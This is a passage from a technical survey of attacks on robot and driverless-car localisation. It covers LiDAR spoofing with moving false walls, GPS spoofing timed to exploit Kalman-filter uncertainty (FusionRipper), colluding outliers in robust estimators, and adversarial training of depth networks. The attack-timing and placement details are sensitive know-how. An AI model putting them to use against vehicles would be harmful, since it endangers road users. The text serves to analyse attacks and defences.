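Only the removal attack produced the paper's headline result, an error of more than 4.2 m for all three algorithms. Injection was more effective than removal in most of the simulations but less effective on the real vehicle, where the false points reached only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers. Even the smallest error on the real vehicle, 2.8 m, is serious on a local road, where a car touches the lane line after drifting 0.29 m.

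The test conditions favoured the attacker. Localisation used LiDAR alone, without an inertial unit or satellite positioning, and the experimenters limited the sensor's range to 50 m so that the score would vary along the course. This limit excluded distant buildings that might have kept the position estimate from shifting. The errors are differences between the paths predicted with and without the attack, which are weaker evidence than a measured departure from the lane.

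The score is a useful but rough warning sign. Nagata and colleagues put the danger threshold at −1,000, but injection caused an average error of 7.7 m in KISS-ICP in the band just below it. Results above the threshold varied widely. For hdl_localization, the average error was 3.0 m with a standard deviation of 5.1 m, which means many attacks at vulnerable places must have had little effect.

The score is also a poor guide to where an attacker should put the device. In simulated removal attacks, random placement caused an average error of 1.1 m, while placement at the ten highest-scoring points on the route caused only 0.4 m. The error rose to 14.1 m when Nagata and colleagues identified the objects that the important points belonged to and targeted those objects. These results suggest that an operator who wants to protect a site should examine the lone building or wall that localisation depends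 on, as well as the stretch of road.

Other matching methods also depend on a few structures. Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues found in *WIP* (2025), a work-in-progress paper, that the widely used normal distributions transform relies mainly on the parts of the stored map near the vehicle, and that this makes it susceptible to gradual manipulation.

### Attacks among buildings and indoors

Early attacks failed in streets and rooms full of distinct surfaces because the points outside the attacked sector were enough to determine the robot's pose. The design of the false wall also weakened these attacks. It curved around the robot like part of a cylinder, so its points pulled the pose estimate in different directions, and it stayed at a fixed distance, so it added little new error from one scan to the next.

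*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) changed both properties. Its false surface is a flat wall or a right-angled corner, whose points pull the pose estimate the same way. The surface also moves towards or away from the robot, so the robot appears to have moved with each new scan. If 200 true points and 400 false ones constrain the same direction, and the false ones shift by 30 cm between two scans, least squares with fixed point pairs attributes 20 cm of motion to the robot. At ten scans per second, a stationary robot would appear to move at 2 m/s.

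Scan-matching software normally ignores pairs of points that are too far apart, which limits how fast the false wall can move. In the simulations, the error was largest when the wall moved almost exactly the maximum permitted distance between scans. A test that discards large jumps therefore does not stop an attacker who moves the wall in many jumps just below the limit.

Nagata and colleagues simulated spoofing devices at 100 places along each of three recorded routes and counted an attack as successful if the position error reached 3 m. The moving wall succeeded in 87.2% of cases on average, compared with 22.8% for the fixed, curved wall. Flat and corner-shaped walls stayed effective with about half the angular range that the curved wall needed.

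Two of the three systems tested, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, combine LiDAR with an inertial unit. The SLAMSpoof paper had suggested this as a possible countermeasure a year earlier. Its failure in these tests shows that merging inertial data into the estimate is not enough by itself, although the same paper's defence, ISD-SLAM, uses inertial data as a separate check.

In a real indoor test, the attack succeeded in nearly 100% of runs on all three systems. The runs were 100 calculations on each recorded dataset with different random starting values, not separate physical attacks. The high rate therefore shows that the result did not depend on those values, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the attack would work in other rooms. The attacker also has to know the LiDAR's scan pattern, and Nagata and colleagues expect less success against newer sensors that randomise their timing or give their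 pulses a signature.

### Letting a network choose the points

Both of these attacks use geometry to place false points, whereas *SLACK* (Kumar, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to place them. It learns from pairs of simulated scans of the same place, one with moving objects such as cars and one without. A second network learns to distinguish these mixed pairs from pairs in which both scans contain moving objects. The first network then learns to alter a scan without moving objects until the second classifies it as containing them. The result should look like ordinary traffic rather than noise.

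Kumar and colleagues ran Cartographer, Google's LiDAR SLAM system, on the altered scans and, for comparison, on scans in which they had disturbed the same number of points at random. The table shows the absolute trajectory error in metres for five of the ten KITTI driving recordings.

| Recording | No attack | Random disturbance | SLACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 40.5 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 144.3 | 142.5 |
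| 8 | 196.5 | 191.6 | 194.6 |
| 9 | 11.9 | 31.0 | 221.7 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 48.6 | 109.0 |

The learned placement clearly did more damage than random placement on recordings 5, 9 and 10, but on recording 6 random points were just as harmful. On recording 9, the trajectory error grew almost twentyfold under attack, while the relative pose error fell slightly, from 1.77 to 1.49, so motion estimates over short stretches were no worse on the whole. A single badly estimated turn or a failed loop closure would produce this pattern.

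The paper reports that SLACK did not affect recordings with several loop closures, such as 2 and 8, and suggests that the closures corrected the error. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is poor because Cartographer was already wrong by 139 m on recording 2 and 196 m on recording 8 without any attack, so an attack could hardly make its estimates worse.

Kumar and colleagues also assume full access to the model and the LiDAR data, for example through a compromised software update. *SLACK* therefore reveals more about which points SLAM depends on than about what an attacker at the roadside could do. Its network also failed on data from a simpler, 16-beam LiDAR.

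### The case for combining sensors

Sensor fusion should make these attacks harder. A driverless car typically combines LiDAR with satellite positioning and an inertial unit. False signals sent to either the LiDAR or the satellite receiver do not affect the other. To make the sensor readings agree on a wrong position, an attacker would have to spoof several sensors at once, with different equipment and matching errors.

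The argument holds as long as each sensor keeps its influence. However, most fusion software uses a Kalman filter rather than a vote. The filter repeatedly predicts the vehicle's position from its last estimate and the inertial data, then shifts this prediction towards each new measurement. The size of the shift depends on the uncertainty the filter assigns to the prediction and to the measurement.

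In one dimension, let the LiDAR put the car at position $x_L$ with standard deviation $\sigma_L$, and let the satellite receiver put it at $x_G$ with standard deviation $\sigma_G$. The best combination of the two is a weighted average:

$$\hat x = (1-w)\,x_L + w\,x_G, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_L^2}{\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_G^2}.$$

A filter usually also rejects a measurement that lies too far from the current estimate. A common rule sets the limit at 1.96 times the combined standard deviation, $\sqrt{\sigma_L^2+\sigma_G^2}$. The next table shows what happens to a false satellite position if the LiDAR position becomes less certain, with $\sigma_G$ at 10 cm and the LiDAR position as the current estimate.

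| LiDAR standard deviation | Weight of the satellite position | Largest false offset that passes | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 20% | 22 cm | 4 cm |
| 30 cm | 90% | 62 cm | 56 cm |

When the fusion system is less certain of its position, it accepts a larger false satellite reading and gives that reading more weight, even though the satellite receiver is no more accurate than before. The error grows by a factor of 13.

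The error can persist after the LiDAR recovers. After the second case, the combined estimate is wrong by 56 cm, but its calculated standard deviation is only 9.5 cm. When the LiDAR reports the correct position again, accurate to 5 cm, the filter accepts the measurement only if it is within 1.96 × √(9.5² + 5²) = 21 cm of the estimate. The gap is 56 cm, so the filter rejects the correct measurement as an outlier. The attacker can then move the false position further from the true one in steps that each pass the test.

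### How FusionRipper waits for its moment

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, found this behaviour in the fusion software of Apollo, Baidu's driving system, and called it the take-over effect. They first searched for the most damaging sequence of false satellite positions over ten seconds. On artificial data without sensor noise, the best attack moved the position estimate by less than 8 cm. On a real recording, the best attack caused an error of less than 0.895 m, the amount that would take a car off a local road, in 76% of the ten-second windows. But in 14% of the windows the error exceeded 2 m, and in all of these it grew exponentially.

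Fusion protected the car most of the time. It failed mainly when the filter assigned high uncertainty to its own estimate or to the LiDAR position. Each of these uncertainties correlated with the take-over effect at only about 0.4, which leaves much of the variation unexplained.

An attacker cannot read the fusion filter's uncertainties but can see how the car drives. In Shen and colleagues' FusionRipper attack, the attacker follows the victim's car and shifts its satellite position slightly to one side. This normally has little effect. When the filter becomes uncertain, however, its estimate moves towards the false position, and the controller steers the car the opposite way, towards what it calculates as the middle of the lane. When the attacker sees this drift, they rapidly increase the false offset.

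The attack works because of its timing. On the Apollo recording, it shifted the position estimate far enough to leave the road in 98.0% of cases, compared with 14.1% for a constant offset alone, 10.1% for rapidly increasing the offset without waiting, and 3.7% for random false positions.

### What the 97% measures

Shen and colleagues tested attacks lasting up to two minutes on six recordings of real drives. They report that, in each recording, the attack succeeded from at least 97% of possible starting times when the goal was to make the car leave the road, and from at least 91.3% when the goal was to make it enter the oncoming lane. These rates do not measure the share of cars that would be vulnerable.

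Both figures also come from the attack parameters that worked best on each recording, which an attacker would not know beforehand. When Shen and colleagues chose the parameters using other drives by the same vehicle, the average success rates were still high, at 84.2% and 80.7%.

The experimenters wrote false positions into the recorded data instead of transmitting a false signal, so these tests did not check whether a forged signal could capture a real receiver without setting off its alarms. They also assumed that the attacker could track a moving car to within about 6 cm. When that error was tripled and the receiver's reported uncertainty varied more, the success rates on the Apollo recording fell to 84.3% and 74.2%.

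Five of the six recordings lacked the detailed map that Apollo's LiDAR localisation requires, so Shen and colleagues replaced its output with the true position. They argue that this made the attack harder, since the real LiDAR estimate would have been less accurate. The argument is reasonable, but only one recording, a drive of about four minutes, tested the complete set of sensors.

Recorded sensor data also does not change when an attack makes the car steer differently. Shen and colleagues therefore calculated how Apollo's steering would have changed the data on that one drive, and the success rates hardly changed (97.0% and 93.9%). They also ran the full driving software in a simulator, where the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in the other. They did not test the attack on a real car because of the cost and the laws on satellite spoofing. Apollo's localisation also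 did not include a check against painted lane markings, which Shen, Luo and colleagues later explored in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to other companies' cars, because Apollo was the only production-grade fusion system whose software was publicly available. The attack also succeeded on two general-purpose filters, but so did random false positions in most cases, so those results are weak evidence about a well-tuned filter. Before publication, Shen and colleagues warned 29 companies that were developing or testing driverless cars. According to Synced (2021), 17 had started to investigate and one was working on a fix.

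Later work has looked for weak moments that an attacker could predict instead of waiting for them. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) examines cars cruising at high speed, pulling away from a standstill or accelerating out of a turn. *SSD* (2025) reports that a drone's filter gives satellite positions more weight during manoeuvres, which amplifies a false signal's effect. If this holds for other vehicles, an attacker could choose a junction in advance, much as SLAMSpoof chooses a vulnerable stretch of road.

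### Satellite spoofing outside the laboratory

Satellite spoofing, which sends false signals to a receiver, is already common, unlike every other attack described so far. But many records mix spoofing with jamming, which drowns out the true signals without replacing them. A jammed receiver usually shows that it has no position, whereas a spoofed one gives a wrong position as if it were correct.

Aviation has the clearest figures for spoofing. OBOZ.UA's *Цифрова пастка*, an October 2026 article relaying reporting by *The Telegraph*, gives the number of flights affected on 1 August as 27 in 2023, 1,394 in 2024, 806 in 2025 and 1,444 in 2026. Single days are a crude sample, but the rise after 2023 is far too large to be explained by the choice of date. Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* reports an estimate by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament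 Research that spoofing in civil aviation rose by 500% between January and August 2024. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* attributes a figure of 36,253 events between January 2023 and September 2024 to the International Civil Aviation Organization, but this covers interference in general, not only spoofing.

RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) describes Georgia Tech research that found 22 places where GPS spoofing is frequent. RNTF, which campaigns for alternatives to GPS, introduces the study with the grounding of the *MSC Antonia* off Jeddah in May 2025. Only an accident investigation could establish how much a false position contributed to the grounding.

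Other maritime reports concern jamming or do not specify the type of interference. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, describe an incident involving seven ships near Long Beach on 29 January 2026. The maritime intelligence company Windward counted an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day in the third quarter of 2026, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*. The same article reports that on 1 October the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency told mariners to practise finding their position by radar, eye and the stars.

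Most of the spoofing that affects airliners is a side effect of military defences against drones, according to the experts in the *Telegraph* report. Spoofing made one aircraft over Poland appear to be in Lima, Peru. A car's fusion filter would reject such a jump and continue with LiDAR and inertial data. FusionRipper requires false positions that start within a metre or two of the truth and follow one particular car. The incidents show that people transmit false signals over large areas, but none of these reports describes anyone using them to steer a driverless car out of its lane.

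## Why consistent false measurements defeat geometric estimators

A false satellite position 50 cm to the left of the true one is much harder to reject than one in Lima, especially if the LiDAR scan fits it almost as well. Many of the attacks described so far rely on agreement of this kind, and they fit a common argument with three premises:

1. A geometric estimator accepts the geometry on which its measurements agree best.
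2. An attacker can supply false measurements that agree with one another on the same wrong geometry. Such measurements are colluding outliers.
3. The colluding outliers have more support than the true measurements, or the true measurements constrain the quantity too weakly to contradict them.

When all three hold, the estimator returns the wrong geometry even though its software works exactly as designed.

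### Sixty scattered errors or forty-five that agree

Suppose a robot with a depth camera has 100 matches between two frames, each a pair of 3D points, and uses them to estimate how it moved. Three matches determine a motion, so RANSAC draws three at a time. If 40 matches are correct and 60 are wrong in random ways, about 6% of the samples contain only correct matches, and roughly 70 draws give a 99% chance of at least one such sample. The motion calculated from a correct sample agrees with all 40 correct matches. A motion calculated from any other sample fits its own three matches and perhaps one or two more by chance. RANSAC therefore finds the true motion, although most of the matches are wrong.

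Now suppose that 40 matches are correct, 45 agree on a motion 30 cm to the left of the true one, and 15 are scattered. There are fewer wrong matches than before, but RANSAC returns the false motion because it has 45 inliers and the true motion has only 40. Extra draws make RANSAC more certain to find the false motion. A stricter tolerance does not help if the false matches agree with one another as precisely as the true ones do.

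The attacker in this example needs only 41 consistent false matches, less than half of the total, because the scattered errors support neither the true motion nor the false one. If all 100 matches were initially correct, an attacker who could only add false matches would need 101. An attacker who also hid a true match with each false one added would need 51. A poster on a textured wall both adds features and hides those behind it.

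Colluding outliers also occur without an attacker. Carlone's example is a large moving object in front of a robot's camera, which may contain most of the image features and so dominate the estimate of the robot's own motion. *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models* (Lajoie, Hu and colleagues, 2019) notes that a robot passing through a place that resembles another collects a series of false loop closures, all consistent with the same wrong location. An attacker who imitates such a place reproduces this fault.

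### How many false measurements an estimator can withstand

The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest share of false measurements that can make its error arbitrarily large. For the mean of n readings it is 1/n, because an attacker can shift the mean by any amount by changing one reading. For the median it is about one half.

A loss function that limits the effect of large errors can still have a low breakdown point. Suppose a robot estimates the scale of a map, in metres per map unit, from five known lengths. Four are 1 unit long and correctly measured as 1 m. The fifth is 10 units long, but an attacker makes it measure 20 m instead of 10 m. The absolute errors add up to 10 m at the true scale of 1 but only 4 m at a scale of 2, so a method that minimises their sum chooses 2. If the attacker raises the false measurement to 200 m, the estimated scale rises to 20.

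The Huber loss does no better here. With a threshold of 0.5 m it gives a scale of 1.98, although it kept the estimate close to the truth in the earlier example of five distance readings. The results differ because long lengths influence the scale more than short ones, whereas the five readings had equal influence. Lajoie and colleagues warn that a single bad outlier can compromise both the Huber loss and the sum of absolute errors. Truncated least squares with a limit of 0.5 m keeps the correct scale, because its total penalty is 0.25 at a scale of 1 and 1.00 at a scale of 2.

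No estimator that returns a single answer can have a breakdown point above one half. If 50 matches agree on motion A and 50 on motion B, the data are identical whichever half the attacker forged, so an estimator that picks either motion will be wrong in one of the two cases. RANSAC succeeded with 60 scattered errors because the breakdown point describes the worst possible errors, and scattered errors are much easier to reject.

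### What an estimation contract guarantees

Carlone uses the term "estimation contract" for a set of conditions on the input that guarantee an algorithm will return an answer close to the truth. The contracts assume an adversary who knows the true measurements and can replace a given share of them with anything. All the conditions concern the measurements the adversary leaves unchanged.

The simplest contract applies to consensus maximisation, with $\bar c$ as the largest error an inlier may have. Let n be the number of measurements, α the share that are true, and $\bar d$ the smallest number that can determine an answer. The contract requires

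$$\alpha n \;\ge\; \frac{n+\bar d}{2},$$

and it also requires every group of $\bar d$ true measurements to determine the answer on its own. For the 100 matches in the example, $\bar d$ is 3, so at least 52 must be correct. With 40 correct matches, RANSAC had no guarantee in either case.

The proof has two steps:

1. The true answer explains αn measurements, so the largest consistent set has at least that many. Two sets of this size, drawn from n measurements, must share at least (2α − 1)n members. The chosen set therefore includes at least $\bar d$ true measurements.
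2. Both the true answer and the chosen one explain these shared measurements to within $\bar c$. The two answers can therefore differ only by an amount that changes each shared measurement by at most $2\bar c$.

The error then satisfies

$$\lVert \hat x - x^{\circ}\rVert \;\le\; \frac{2\sqrt{m}\,\bar c}{\sigma_{\min}},$$

where $\hat x$ is the estimate, $x^{\circ}$ is the truth and m is the number of shared measurements that the calculation uses. The value $\sigma_{\min}$ is small if some change in the answer would hardly affect those measurements. In the simplest case, nine sensors measure one distance, and five of them are correct to within 2 cm. Any answer that five sensors support must agree with at least one correct sensor, so it is at most 4 cm from the truth, whatever the other four report.

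### When a true majority still loses

The second condition matters as much as the number of true measurements. Carlone illustrates this with a plane fitted to 15 points, of which 9 are true and 6 false. Three points determine a plane, so 9 true points are just enough to meet the first condition. But 4 of the true points lie on a straight line, and the attacker places the 6 false points on another plane through that line. The false plane then fits 10 points and the true plane only 9. Carlone describes such measurements as easily "stolen" by an adversary because they are compatible with several answers.

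In the corridor from the previous section, an attacker can shift the position estimate by 1 m with false points that make up only about 1% of the scan. The 1,000 side-wall points fit every position along the corridor equally well, and only 10 points on door frames identify the true one. If the attacker adds 11 false door-frame points, all shifted by 1 m, the false position has 1,011 inliers and the true one has 1,010. SLAMSpoof uses a vulnerability score to find such places.

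A robot cannot check all the assumptions its estimator relies on while it operates, because it doesn't know which measurements are true. A designer can check some of them in advance, for example by searching a map for places where few surfaces constrain the robot's position in some direction, and adding landmarks there.

The bounds are also loose. Carlone tested them on a truncated least-squares solver that estimated the rotation between two views from 50 pairs of directions. With random outliers, the actual error stayed below 1 degree at every outlier rate tested. The bound calculated from groups of five measurements exceeded the largest possible rotation error, so it gave no information. A bound calculated from all the shared measurements was better, but it requires knowing the true inliers, which is possible only in simulation.

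Carlone also derives contracts that hold whether or not a solver can prove that it has found the best fit. One requires that no small group of true measurements has far more influence than the rest. Real image data usually met this condition, but the contract tolerates only about one outlier in 10,000 measurements, and fewer than one in 200 even in the most computationally expensive version tested. Another requires that any error in the answer would show up in most of the true measurements. In the ordinary rotation problem, this condition held only with about 10% outliers or fewer, though it held with up to 50% in an easier problem where each measurement determined the rotation by itself. These contracts identify conditions that make data safe, but they do not yet cover the outlier rates that robots commonly face.

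### Hard to compute, and wrong even when computed

Finding the largest consistent set, known as consensus maximisation, is difficult even without an attacker. There are about 10²⁸ ways to choose which 60 of 100 matches to discard. *Robust Fitting in Computer Vision* (Chin, Cai and Neumann, 2018) proves several hardness results for consensus maximisation and concludes that it is fundamentally intractable. *Outlier-Robust Spatial Perception* (2019) shows that, in the worst case, no algorithm can find even an approximately best set of outliers to reject in close to polynomial time. *Robust Fitting on a Gate Quantum Computer* (2024) still lists the available options as exhaustive search and convex relaxation, which solves an easier version of the problem.

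These results matter most when there are many unknowns. To estimate the motion between two frames, a computer could try all 161,700 groups of three matches. A SLAM trajectory may have thousands of unknowns, which is too many for an exhaustive search. An attacker could in principle construct a SLAM problem that a solver cannot finish in time, but none of the attacks described so far depends on this.

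Certifiable solvers avoid the worst case in many practical problems. *TEASER* (Yang, Shi and Carlone, 2020) describes one that aligns two sets of 3D points when many of the proposed pairs are wrong. The solver minimises the truncated least-squares penalty and can prove that its answer is optimal. The proof uses a convex relaxation, which allows extra solutions, so its minimum is no higher than the original problem's. If the solver's answer has a penalty equal to this minimum, no other answer can have a lower penalty. A faster version, TEASER++, finds the rotation by another method and then checks whether it is optimal.

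The certificate proves that no other alignment fits the given pairs better, but not that the pairs are genuine. In the example with 45 colluding matches, if the penalty is 1 for a rejected match and averages 0.1 for an inlier, the true motion has a total penalty of 40 × 0.1 + 60 = 64, and the false one has 45 × 0.1 + 55 = 59.5. A certifiable solver would prove that the false motion has the lower penalty.

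Carlone's experiments with colluding outliers confirm this. All the false pairs came from a second, randomly chosen rotation, so they agreed with one another. The solver found the true rotation when fewer than half the pairs were false, and the false rotation when more than half were. Its relaxation remained exact throughout, so the wrong rotations also counted as certified. Carlone suggests that a robot could trust an estimate with such a certificate. Under attack, this is safe only if the true measurements also satisfy the contract.

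High outlier tolerance in a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of resistance to attack. *A Polynomial-time Solution for Robust Registration with Extreme Outlier Rates* (2019) introduces TEASER and reports that it tolerates up to 99% false pairs. Carlone notes that solvers of this type achieve such results with random outliers. If 10 of 1,000 pairs are true and 990 are random, the random ones are unlikely to form a group of 10 that agree. An attacker who made 11 of them, or 1.1% of the data, agree on a false alignment could change the answer.

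### Returning several answers

When outliers may be the majority, an estimator can still provide a guarantee if it returns a list of candidates instead of a single answer. This approach, called list-decodable estimation, requires a lower limit on the share of true measurements and guarantees with high probability that at least one candidate is close to the truth. In the version that Carlone adapts, the list has N/α candidates, where α is the share of true measurements and N is a number the user chooses. With N = 10 and 20% true measurements, the list has 50 candidates, and the probability that one of them is within the error bound is at least 99%, provided that the true measurements meet the condition described above for revealing errors.

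Carlone's experiments used a simpler algorithm that lacks this guarantee but worked well. With 50 pairs of directions, of which 80% agreed on a false rotation, the best candidate in its list was wrong by less than 4 degrees on average. When five different rotations each accounted for 20% of the pairs, the list included a candidate within 2.6 degrees of each rotation. Each problem took about three minutes on a laptop, far too long for a robot that needs several estimates a second.

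For the robot with 40 true and 45 colluding matches, such a list would include both motions. It would show that the data support two incompatible answers, whereas RANSAC returns only one. But the robot could not tell from the matches which one was true. Carlone's error figures are for the best candidate on each list, which the experimenter could identify only by knowing the true rotation. An attacker can also make the list less useful by dividing the false measurements among several wrong answers, as long as each group is large enough to put its answer on the list.

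Lajoie and colleagues deal with colluding loop closures by judging them in groups. Their method gives each closure a switch θ, which is +1 if the method accepts the closure and −1 if it rejects it. For two closures a and b that are likely to be right or wrong together, it adds the term

$$-\,c\,\theta_a\theta_b, \qquad c>0,$$

to the quantity that the back end minimises. This lowers the total when both switches have the same value, so evidence against one closure also counts against the other. The method produced correct maps even when half of the loop closures were false and strongly correlated.

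It does this by relying on the odometry, on the grounds that similar-looking places mislead a camera's place recognition but not the robot's measured motion. This is risky under attack if the odometry also comes from the camera. A patch that distorts the estimated path could make a false loop closure fit the odometry, and the term that links the closures would then favour accepting the rest of its group.

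### Counting sensors instead of matches

The same reasoning applies to whole sensors. Suppose three noise-free sensors measure a robot's position along a track, and an attacker controls one of them. If they report 10 m, 10 m and 12 m, the position is 10 m, because the attacker can falsify only one reading. With only two sensors, reporting 10 m and 12 m, the robot can detect that one reading is false but cannot determine which.

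Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, generalise this to systems that change over time. They had earlier worked on attacks that falsify the wheel-speed measurements of anti-lock brakes. Leaving out the known control inputs, they describe the system by

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t) + a(t),$$

where x is the state (for a robot, its position and speed), A describes how the state changes, y is the list of sensor readings and C describes how they depend on the state. The attack a(t) can take any value for at most k sensors and is zero for the rest. A system is observable if its sensor readings over time determine the state. It is k-sparse observable if this remains true after removing any k sensors.

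Shoukry and Tabuada prove that a robot can recover the state despite k falsified sensors if and only if the system is 2k-sparse observable, meaning that the state can still be determined after any 2k sensors are removed. The factor of 2 arises because the same measurements could come from state x with one group of k sensors falsified, or from state x′ with a different group of k falsified. The two groups can contain 2k sensors in total, and only the remaining sensors, which are correct in either case, can distinguish x from x′. Recovery is therefore impossible once the attacker controls half of the sensors, because removing 2k sensors would leave none.

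*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) relates the problem to error-correcting codes. A code can detect k errors if any two valid messages differ in at least k + 1 places, but to correct them it needs a difference of at least 2k + 1. Similarly, two position sensors are enough to detect an attack on one of them, but correcting it takes three.

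Protection against false measurements depends more on what the sensors measure than on how many there are. A car might have a satellite receiver, a LiDAR matched to a map, a camera matched to a map, wheel encoders and an inertial unit. Only the first three can determine its absolute position, since the other two measure motion and can't determine where the car started. The five sensors therefore protect the position estimate against one falsified sensor, not two. In a tunnel with plain walls, the LiDAR can no longer determine the car's position along the road, so the car may be able to detect an attack but not correct it.

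Apollo's fusion software, which FusionRipper attacked, used LiDAR and satellite signals as its two sources of absolute position. Under this theorem, the software could detect that the two disagreed but could not determine from their readings alone which was false. FusionRipper exploited how the Kalman filter resolved the disagreement.

### Noise and changing attacks

Real sensors never agree exactly, so a small disagreement does not prove an attack. When one of three sensors is falsified, Mishra and colleagues look for a pair whose readings stay consistent over a long period with the estimate calculated from that pair alone. If each sensor has an independent random error of 10 cm, a persistent 5 cm offset between two of them can't be detected from a single reading. Averaging over 100 readings shrinks the random part of their difference to about 1.4 cm, and the offset becomes noticeable.

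Their method guarantees that the average squared error will be almost no greater than it would be with the least informative set of honest sensors that the attacker could leave, even if it does not identify every falsified sensor. They prove that no method can guarantee a smaller error, because the attacker could make the falsified sensors report zero.

These theorems assume linear dynamics and an attacker who controls the same set of sensors throughout. A turning robot has nonlinear dynamics, and an attacker near a road might disturb the camera first and the LiDAR later. If the method needs readings over a long period to expose a small offset, an attacker who switches sensors or moves the car quickly may do the damage before the method detects it.

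Counting sensors is also meaningful only if one attack cannot falsify several of them at once. Two programs that use the same camera count as one sensor, because a misleading pattern in front of the camera can corrupt the output of both. VGGT's depth maps and camera poses also count as one, because both are computed from the same images.

### How well the attacks fit the argument

The argument applies to a wide range of attacks, though false measurements get their support in different ways:

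| Attack | What agrees on the false geometry | Why the estimator accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving projection in front of a camera | Matches on the screen | They can outnumber the rest, in one simulation once the screen filled about half of the view |
| Image noise that shifts an object's keypoints | All of its keypoints | No correct keypoints remain |
| Repeated pattern in front of a stereo camera | Pixels that match one period too far along | The correct match fits no better |
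| Moving false wall in a LiDAR scan | Points on a flat surface | They outweigh the true points that constrain the same direction |
| False satellite position | A single reading at a time | The filter gives it most of the weight |

The Kalman filter in the last row weights its inputs instead of counting them, which is why the first premise refers to the best agreement and not to the largest number of measurements. An attacker needs false measurements that agree with each other mainly when the estimator rejects isolated outliers.

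Networks that compute geometry in one pass do not count inliers, so it is less certain that they choose the geometry with the most support. Song and colleagues' noise for VGGT, one such network, worked better when the generator coordinated it across views. This suggests that agreement still matters, but does not establish that VGGT chooses the best-supported geometry.

Other attacks destroy true measurements without creating false ones that agree with each other. Image noise can do this to a SLAM system's matches, and jamming does it to satellite signals. Counting inliers helps detect these attacks because the count falls sharply, whereas it can stay high during a successful attack with colluding outliers.

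### Depth without a vote

A network that estimates depth from a single image converts brightness values directly into distances, with no matches to compare or residuals to check. RANSAC could not protect it, because there are no redundant measurements from which to discard the false ones. Sparse observability fails even without an attacker, because one image does not determine the scale of the scene.

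The argument might still apply if the visual cues in an image counted as measurements. For a car 10 m away, the width and the point of contact with the road could both give the correct distance. If an attacker shifts the apparent contact point to give 15 m, the width still gives 10 m, and a system that compared the two could notice the conflict. But the four networks that van Dijk and de Croon tested followed the car's position and ignored its size, so in effect they relied on one measurement.

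When a photograph of a street fills the camera's whole view, all the depth cues are false, but they agree with one another because they came from a real street. This is the closest equivalent in single-image depth estimation to mutually consistent outliers.

The abstract pattern of an optimised patch need not contain consistent false sizes or shadows. It can work because the network's output is sensitive to particular combinations of pixels. Reliance on learned cues is therefore a separate weakness from the estimator's reliance on agreement between measurements.

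Attacks on keypoints need both weaknesses, a sensitive network and a pose solver that accepts measurements when they agree with each other. A less sensitive network would make these attacks harder but would do little against a moving projection, because the software already matches the projection's features correctly.

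## Training, filtering and certifying perception networks

Engineers can make a perception network less sensitive to an attacker's changes by training it on attacked images or filtering its input. They can also try to prove that no change in a stated set moves the output too far. All three defences protect the step from pixels to depth or keypoints.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Suppose an engineer puts a filter T in front of a depth network g. The easiest test reuses noise that an attacker made for g alone and measures the error of g(T(I + δ)). But an attacker who knows about the filter will look for

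$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(g(T(I+\delta)),\,D\bigr),$$

and the old noise is only one of the candidates in this search. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. After Wong and colleagues retrained the stereo network PSMNet, for example, it resisted the old noise much better than new noise calculated against it.

An adaptive attack can also fail for technical reasons. Suppose a filter rounds each brightness value to 0, 0.5 or 1. Raising a pixel from 0.245 to 0.255 changes its rounded value from 0 to 0.5, so the filter magnifies the change fifty times. But the gradient of the rounding is zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction in which to change the image. The attacker can avoid this problem with a straight-through estimator, which rounds the image in the forward pass but ignores the rounding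 when calculating the gradient.

Every attack that researchers try gives a lower bound on the worst possible error, and only a proof gives an upper bound. An attacker who knows more about the system can ignore the extra knowledge, so a better-informed attack should do at least as much damage as a less-informed one. If it does less, it has not found the most damaging change, and the lower bound it gives is too low.

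### Training on a car pasted into two views

In adversarial training, a network learns from attacked images paired with the correct answers. For depth, these answers usually come from LiDAR, but networks such as Monodepth2 learn without it. During training, Monodepth2 estimates the depth of one view, uses it to calculate where each pixel should appear in a neighbouring view, and copies the colours from there to reconstruct the first view. If the depth is correct, the reconstruction matches the original image.

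Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation Against Physical-World Attacks*, adapted this scheme to attacked images:

1. Treat a photograph of the back of a car as a flat board of the car's real size. Paste it into two neighbouring views of a street, $I_t$ and $I_s$, as it would look from 5 to 10 m away at an angle of up to 30 degrees.
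2. Alter the car in $I_t$ so that the network places it as far away as possible. The attack may change only a tenth of the car's pixels but can give them any colour, much as a printed patch could. Call the altered view $I'_t$.
3. Let the network estimate depth from $I'_t$.
4. Use this depth to rebuild the view from the pixels of $I_s$, and compare the result with the unaltered $I_t$.

Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to solve

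$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathrm{pe}\bigl(I_t,\; W(I_s,\, D_\theta(I'_t))\bigr),$$

where $D_\theta$ is the estimated depth, W rearranges the pixels of $I_s$ according to that depth, and pe measures how much two pictures differ. The cameras that recorded KITTI are 0.54 m apart. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a car at 7 m has a disparity of 54 pixels. If the attack makes it appear to be at 14 m, the rebuilding step uses a disparity of 27 pixels and copies colours from the wrong part of the car. A tail light might appear where the number plate should be, and the training penalises the mismatch.

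The method assumes that a wrong depth produces a visibly wrong picture, which may not hold for a plain white door because the copied pixels have the same colour as the right ones. It also assumes that attacks lie on a roughly flat surface, which suits printed patches better than camouflage that covers a whole car.

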